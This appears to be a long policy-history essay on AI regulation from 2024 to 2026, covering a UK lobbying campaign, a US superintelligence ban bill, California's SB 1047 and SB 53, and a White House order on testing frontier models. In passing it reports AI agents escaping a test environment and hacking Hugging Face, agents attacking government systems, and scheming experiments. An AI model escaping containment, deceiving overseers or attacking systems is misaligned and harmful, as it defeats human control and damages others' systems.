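A week later the government tabled a new clause. Ministers presented it as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) interpreted the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of the company's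 critical suppliers, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run its own tests and penalise it for refusing.

Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial changes, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. Smith also argued that Britain should not put off foreign AI companies, because it depends on their models, and cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The complaint about scrutiny is fair, because so much depends on regulations that nobody has yet seen. The figures are less worrying than they sound, because the British rate was 7% without such a law, and the rate in the EU, which has had one since 2025, was only four percentage points higher.

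Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Such bills usually come up at the end of a Friday's business, when a single MP's objection is enough to block them, and the government opposed this one, so it had no realistic way forward. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Backbench debates do not bind the government. On 6 December the business secretary was still rejecting even a legal duty to test models before release.

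### What the campaign can claim

Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened without the engagement, and this test is easy to apply to most of these events. ControlAI helped write Lord Fairfax's speech and NC12, and drafted Sobel's bill. Without ControlAI, none of the three would have existed in the same form, and most of the signatories would probably never have spoken publicly about extinction.

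The campaign can claim some credit for the government's clause. Sobel had tried to add AI powers to the same bill seven months earlier, and the letter from the former ministers arrived five weeks before the clause appeared. Narayan used the phrase "loss of control", which campaigners had been pressing on Parliament for more than a year, and promised to work on the proposals with parliamentarians.

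But ministers had more immediate reasons. AI agents built by American companies had reportedly attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which Breese credits with making many more people aware of superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just shown that they could withhold new models from AISI, which might make any government want inspection powers. The clause fits these events better than it fits the campaign, because ministers proposed neither the emergency shutdown power nor the ban that ControlAI had asked for.

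The agents' attacks look like the focusing event, and ministers might well have written much the same clause if ControlAI had never existed. The campaign probably helped by preparing legislators. When the incidents happened, dozens of MPs and peers already knew the subject and had texts ready, as Kingdon advised. That may have affected how quickly ministers acted, though nobody outside government can tell by how much. Measured against the four results, ControlAI won a great deal of attention and many individual commitments, but the government has not adopted its view of superintelligence or passed any rule it proposed.

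### The same method in Washington

Briefing legislators about AI risk began earlier in the United States. In May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Staffers were mostly willing to hear about extinction, but no law followed. Advocates in Congress usually meet a staffer, sometimes a visiting fellow, who then has to persuade the member, whereas a British MP may well attend a briefing in person.

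According to ControlAI's figures, a little more than one full-time adviser in the United States briefed staff in over 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but only 18 members of Congress. In Canada, a single adviser met 100 legislators in the same time, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Each adviser reached about 11 legislators a month in Canada and fewer than two in the United States.

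Sustaining a campaign in Washington is expensive. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Meanwhile, technology companies and investors prepared to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections, through two political funds, to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI.

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after a bill to ban superintelligence reached Parliament, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented one in Congress. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Developers would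 then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. ControlAI had said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but that does not show how much it contributed to this one.

The bill's definition caused trouble here too. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that by the sponsors' own account some AI already in use has the forbidden traits. The objection has some force, since models already beat people at many mental tasks, and whether the bill covers them depends on how many tasks count. A sponsor could answer that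 tighter wording, which still has to be written, would solve the problem.

The bill had almost no chance of passing because Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump resisted more oversight. But according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), progressives wanted the ban to be a priority for Democrats thinking of running for president. That might bring the idea to many more people than private briefings could, but it could also tie the ban to one party. ControlAI avoided that risk in Britain by recruiting from every large party.

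### Extinction first, or something closer to home?

Advocates disagree about how to open the conversation. ControlAI's advisers raise extinction first because it is their reason for being there. They think a politician who later discovers that a campaigner hid their main worry will not trust that campaigner again. A vaguer message could also produce the wrong law, such as rules against biased hiring software, which would do nothing about a company that loses control of a model in its own laboratory. The campaign's record partly supports them, since 125 people signed a statement containing the word "extinction" even though insiders had said nobody would.

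The case for starting with present harms rests on what politicians did next. In the January debate Baroness Foster, who had endorsed the concern about superintelligence, spent part of her time on talking teddy bears and chatbots. The minister's most concrete promises were also about chatbots. In October the government acted on cyberattacks and misbehaving agents, and Narayan's statement did not mention extinction. The Commons business committee left extinction out of the summary of its November report. Schiff's finding that public discussion of AI's economic side reaches Congress, while discussion of its ethics does not, also supports starting with present harms. So does the harm that the grey goo scenario did to Drexler's other warnings.

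ControlAI's signatures do not show which opening works better, because the group has not reported trying the other one on a comparable set of politicians. It could test this by randomly assigning meetings to open with either extinction or, say, an AI agent that broke into a health department's computers. With 80 meetings of each kind, the test would reliably detect only differences in the signing rate of around 20 percentage points or more, but that would be enough to show whether either approach was a serious mistake.

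The evidence so far suggests that the best way to open a briefing depends on what the advocate wants. Talking about extinction seems to work when the advocate wants a signature or a speech, particularly if the warning comes from famous scientists. Ministers who have to defend a new power in Parliament seem to want an incident they can cite. The two messages are also getting easier to combine, because an agent that ignores its instructions and attacks a government website is both a present harm and a small example of lost control.

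### More briefings or more research?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in May 2025 that people worried about AI were putting too much effort into research and too little into advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. AI companies have financial reasons to take risks, he argued, and a law could change those reasons, but another paper would not. Green-Lowe was trying to keep an advocacy group running at the time, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But García Martínez's account of Parliament supports him. An MP with four overworked staff is not going to find a technical paper and work out what it means, and the companies already employ people to explain their side.

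Research still matters, because nearly everything that persuaded politicians in the briefings came from it, including the scheming experiments and the opinion poll. Politicians also wanted more than ControlAI could at first give them. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they were supposed to do about it, and the advisers then began raising practical steps much earlier. If advocates get many more meetings without better answers to that question, they will use up the goodwill of the people they meet.

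Neither side's figures prove much, because counting researchers and advocates cannot show what one more of either would achieve. The events of 2026 point to a shortage of work between the two jobs, in defining AI in terms that a law can use. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, complained that governments, companies and researchers meant different things by human-level AI, and Lord Leong asked at which level of the technology a law should apply. Sobel and Sanders both found legislators willing to support a ban and then had to define superintelligence in words that a court could apply to a particular model. Researchers had written a great deal about whether such a system would be dangerous, but much less that a parliamentary drafter could copy into a bill.

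## California: a veto, an expert group and a law, 2024–2026

California's bills on frontier AI models relied on deaths, dollars of damage and the computing power used in training, all of which a court can count, so legislators did not need to define superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker one, SB 53. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

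### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it, often help write it, and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode Justice, a youth group; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an offshoot of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement.

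The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

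Before training a model, a developer would have needed protection against its theft, a way to shut it down, and a written protocol for how to test it and when to shut it down. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill prohibited both release and such use if the risk was unreasonable. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

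Developers also had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and the state attorney general could sue those who did not. A court would consider, among other things, whether a company's protocol was worse than those of similar developers. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

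Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024. He dropped plans to create a larger regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to expose developers to perjury charges for lying to it. He also limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for such changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

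### Scientists on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported SB 1047. Supporters argued that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers, so the bill would mostly make them keep their word. They also pointed out that no small company spends $100 million training one model.

The bill's opponents included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, much as British ministers later proposed. Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and discourage them from releasing models that universities could download and study. The final text partly addressed Li's objections: developers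 had to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. They still had to plan for what other people might do by modifying a model, which is much harder once anyone can download it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

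In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave different reasons. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so even basic functions would face strict standards if a large model performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and accepted that California might have to act alone. He wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

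The point about small models supports widening a bill but does not explain why the largest models should go unregulated in the meantime. The threshold is also unlikely to have decided the veto, since the law Newsom signed in 2025 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ calculations.

### The governor's experts

Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead the advisory group. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and Chayes headed Berkeley's computing college. Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to be suspicious of Li's appointment, because she had campaigned against the bill and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had also campaigned against it, had put money into her company, World Labs.

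The wider group was less one-sided. Of the final report's 23 authors, 14 were from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) declined to argue for or against any bill. They ran no experiments and drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, companies' own test results and history. Their analysis was more limited than Newsom's phrase "empirical trajectory analysis" suggested, though it included some striking results, such as an OpenAI model outscoring 94% of expert virologists.

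The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and non-profits. Some commenters doubted that the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. Others disagreed over whether computing power was a useful threshold. In the final version, published on 17 June, the group paid more attention to models that companies use internally, discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and added evidence that the risks of AI being misused for weapons and of loss of control had grown since the veto.

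### Cigarettes, oil and a computer worm

Bommasani and colleagues used three precedents, including tobacco, to argue for acting early. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies had found the same in their own studies but told the public that the question was open. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild sentence of warning on each packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to disclose what they knew, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

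A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade group, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The expert group concluded that governments should use an industry's expertise but have independent people check its claims.

The third precedent was the design of the internet, whose builders had assumed a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student who only wanted to count the machines online released a program that copied itself, and within a day it had infected between 5% and 10% of them. The government prosecuted the student, but the design weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as more people came to depend on the network, a problem Collingridge had described with cars.

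Several commenters objected that AI companies publish safety policies and test results, which tobacco companies never did. The expert group replied that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. A more serious problem with the comparison is that tobacco and oil companies hid what they knew about the harm their products caused, while AI developers may not know whether people could control a much more capable model. If nobody knows, a disclosure rule can't reveal it. The group partly addressed this by arguing that disclosure was not enough without outside evaluators, who needed legal protection because AI companies' terms of service often let the companies ban researchers who expose flaws.

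The expert group argued that companies disclosed too little, citing a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices, security measures and pre-release tests. It suggested that whistleblower protection cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It also proposed requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The group advised starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones, and having officials revise the list as they learned more.

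### What survived into SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, contained little more than whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster when the Senate passed it by 37 votes to none in May 2025. On 9 July, three weeks after the expert group reported, Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and credited the group in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly passed a further amended version in September by 45 votes to 7.

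| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability for harm |
| Safety plans | Written before training; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published framework, which the developer writes and must then follow |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
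| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that hurt nobody | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that cause serious harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The law also lets a company weaken its safety framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But it requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

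The experts influenced the law's text. The legislature cited their work in the law's opening findings. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors (Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project) matched four of the bill's main parts to specific passages in the experts' work. State officials must review the law's definitions every year. They must consider both whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both tests come from the experts' chapter on thresholds.

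Lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions, leaving the Department of Technology to recommend changes. Both cuts went against the advice of the experts, who wanted outside assessment and thresholds that officials could adapt.

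Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people with special whistleblower protection. SB 1047 would have included contractors and unpaid advisers, but SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else keeps California's general protection for reporting lawbreaking. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal therefore has no protection under either rule, which is the gap the experts had identified.

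It is harder to say why the law dropped liability, the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The experts recommended none of the three, and companies had fought them, but Newsom's veto had already made them almost impossible to pass while he was governor.

### Neutral backing or political cover?

The timing suggests that the experts strengthened the law. The veto had killed SB 1047 before they started work, and the bill that the Senate passed in May 2025 did not require safety plans or incident reports. Wiener could add both in July by quoting advice that Newsom himself had commissioned. Newsom could hardly dismiss that advice, especially since Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed SB 1047. Her appointment probably helped Wiener, because her support for disclosure influenced people who had distrusted the earlier bill's sponsors.

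Critics can reply that the expert group let Newsom present a weak law as the scientific answer. Under SB 53, companies write their own safety standards, and the state has no power to reject them. But the experts' report called for more than the legislature passed, including independent checks that the law lacked, so Newsom could present the law that way only by using their advice selectively.

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025, before the California group had published its final report, and New York's governor signed a narrower version that December. The group's work was therefore not the only route to such a law. It mainly gave California's governor a way to change his position. Unlike a standing advisory body such as the Office of Technology Assessment, the group wrote for the person who would sign or veto the next bill, on a question he had asked, and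 published its report three months before he had to decide.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report. Wiener, the law's author, had worried about this kind of event, and he said Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

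Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if it contributes to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required them to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That would probably have included the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk.

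The experts are partly responsible for this, because they had recommended starting with a narrow list. Their own example of aviation supported a broader list, since pilots report near misses so that investigators can learn from them before anyone dies.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and ten others, still calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It recommends that California make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, improve its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Singer and Cuéllar are partly assessing their own work, because they helped write the governor's report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. Outsiders cannot yet judge the reporting system, because incident reports are confidential and the first annual summary is due in 2027.

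The state also has little capacity to use the reports. Its justice department estimated it would need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year, to enforce an earlier version of the bill. But the Office of Emergency Services, which now receives the reports, has hired one of Ziosi's co-authors.

On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced several stronger bills. Two of SB 53's sponsors back AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been (*RTFB*, 2026). SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and could let the state cap how fast models improve. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, but says he would not have a year earlier. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills.

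### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override California's AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill but failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the states' laws stayed in force.

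The latest attempt is a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and override state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet. If Congress passed it as written, it could block parts of the new California bills.

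Supporters of overriding state laws argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and should not have to comply with fifty sets of rules. So far the burden looks modest, because California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows. The argument would be stronger if California passed SB 27, since limiting research in one state could slow development everywhere.

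Bommasani and colleagues had warned about weak federal rules in their account of tobacco, where such rules overrode states that wanted to go further. The outcome for AI would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. SB 53 already allows the state to let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. It also cancels any local law adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so no Californian city can regulate AI in the way Cambridge regulated gene splicing in 1977.

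## The White House and frontier AI, 2025–2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 wanting fewer rules for AI developers, and for a year his administration removed the few federal checks that existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Within about ten weeks, Trump had signed an order for government testing of the most capable models, and his commerce secretary had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

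### "By building"

On his first day in office, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. Three weeks later, Vice-President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts.

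The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department, survived in altered form. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST, the government's standards agency.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the mandate of the same body under a newer name. The center is industry's main contact in government for testing, and it evaluates models under voluntary agreements. It also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its evaluations are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the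 examples, and it is awkward to call "demonstrable" because the worst cases involve models that do not exist yet.

In December 2025 Congress ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) makes the committee responsible for policy on AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The committee must forecast how such systems might arrive, study what rivals are doing, and assess whether commanders could still override the systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Its legal authority ends in December 2027.

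Before Mythos existed, legislators were willing to act on an AI system that nobody had built, but they asked only for a committee and a report. The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the joint chiefs of staff lead the committee, and its listed members are all generals, admirals and Pentagon officials. They are likely to focus more on adopting advanced AI and facing enemies who have it than on the risk that an American company might lose control of it.

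### What Mythos could do

Large programs contain mistakes their makers have not noticed, and some of these mistakes let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Finding one usually takes a skilled person a lot of time, which limits attackers as well as defenders. Mythos removed much of that limit. Axios wrote that models of its class could hunt for flaws with "extraordinary speed and precision". Such models can also write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cites the World Economic Forum.

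Anthropic at first released Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, so that they could look for weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. This head start was valuable because a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and a small bank or hospital can take a long time to do so.

Before the release, Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called in the chief executives of the biggest banks and described the model's abilities as a "step function change", according to Horizon. The Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then. But it is responsible for the security of the financial system, which runs on old, complicated software, and Bessent already had the banks' trust.

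Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, became central because few other officials could have worked around a cabinet secretary's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it, because it would not let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The government now needed Anthropic's help while one of its own departments was trying to shut the company out. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI, listened to Bessent's worries about the banks and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic.

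By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so containing the problem no longer depended on one company's caution. The White House began considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

### The order of 2 June

In May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, still had influence and reportedly intervened to delay the order. The version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

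The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes between the draft executive order and the final one. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some industry officials wanted 14. The final order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of people whom the lead agencies must consult (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

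*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) divides the main work between the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American networks, and CISA, which defends civilian networks.

| Body | Its part in the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators share software flaws and repairs; helps design the model tests and the access scheme |
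| NSA | Helps design both; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| CISA | Helps design both; orders civilian agencies to strengthen their defences |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted on the tests and the access scheme |

The tests are classified and measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Developers take part voluntarily. They may ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose which trusted partners get access next. The order says this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

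Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to get the newest models to soldiers and spies faster. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to build partnerships with willing companies, including joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security from the NSA and the director of national intelligence, and promises a classified annex. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, accused the administration of removing guardrails.

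The memorandum comes closer than the order to addressing loss of control. It directs agencies to prioritise research on "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". But this applies to AI that the government uses. The memorandum puts at least as much emphasis on the risk that a company might switch off a system the military depends on, probably in reaction to the dispute with Anthropic. It does not cover models that a company is still training in its own data centre.

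### Export controls, a week later

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable, a public version of its model with extra safeguards. Within days the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls that restricted foreign access, and the dispute ended with both Mythos and Fable offline. Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that might later extend to other companies. The order had said only that its own provisions did not create licensing, and Lutnick used a separate power.

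CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

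This was the government's most forceful action on frontier AI that year, and it was a binding rule in the terms used for the earlier cases. But it applied to only one company, and no published standard specified which test results would bring other developers the same treatment.

### Who should do the testing?

Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. CAISI had agreements with the developers, and its staff included Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. The center also covered biology and chemistry, where the NSA has less to offer.

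The case for the NSA is that it has some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks. Matt Clifford gave British MPs a similar reason for government testing in 2023. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unfixed, and companies may hesitate to show it everything. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the third lead agency, CISA, as "in tatters", with nearly all its senior career officials gone and a further $700 million budget cut proposed.

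The United States builds most of the leading AI models, but CAISI, its civilian office for testing them, was short of money. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including a share of a two-year loan, and said that Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic's own reports on their latest models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had.

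CAISI regained some influence during the summer. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as having a role in the government's scheme for testing models before deployment.

### Did officials tell CAISI to stop publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Those officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers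 and companies used its findings.

NIST's website does not mention such an instruction, and NIST continued to publish at least some assessments. On 17 July it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI judged the model's general abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of one from February 2026. The Chinese model came out in June, so it was about six months behind in general abilities and four months behind in hacking. Later in July, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model.

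Both reports concerned Chinese models. In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), dated 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that even these reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had directed CAISI to study both. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the featured news item on CAISI's page after the office was renamed in the autumn. On 8 November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the office had stopped publishing its research.

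The evidence fits a partial halt better than a total one. Officials probably blocked reports on American models and allowed some on Chinese ones for a while. They have never explained the policy in public. Secrecy is reasonable to the extent that a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the GLM-5.2 report shows that CAISI could publish something useful without such details. It gave defenders a rough estimate of how long they had before an ability found in the best American models became free to download. The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars, where government engineers run crash tests and share the results with the public.

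### Three heads in four months

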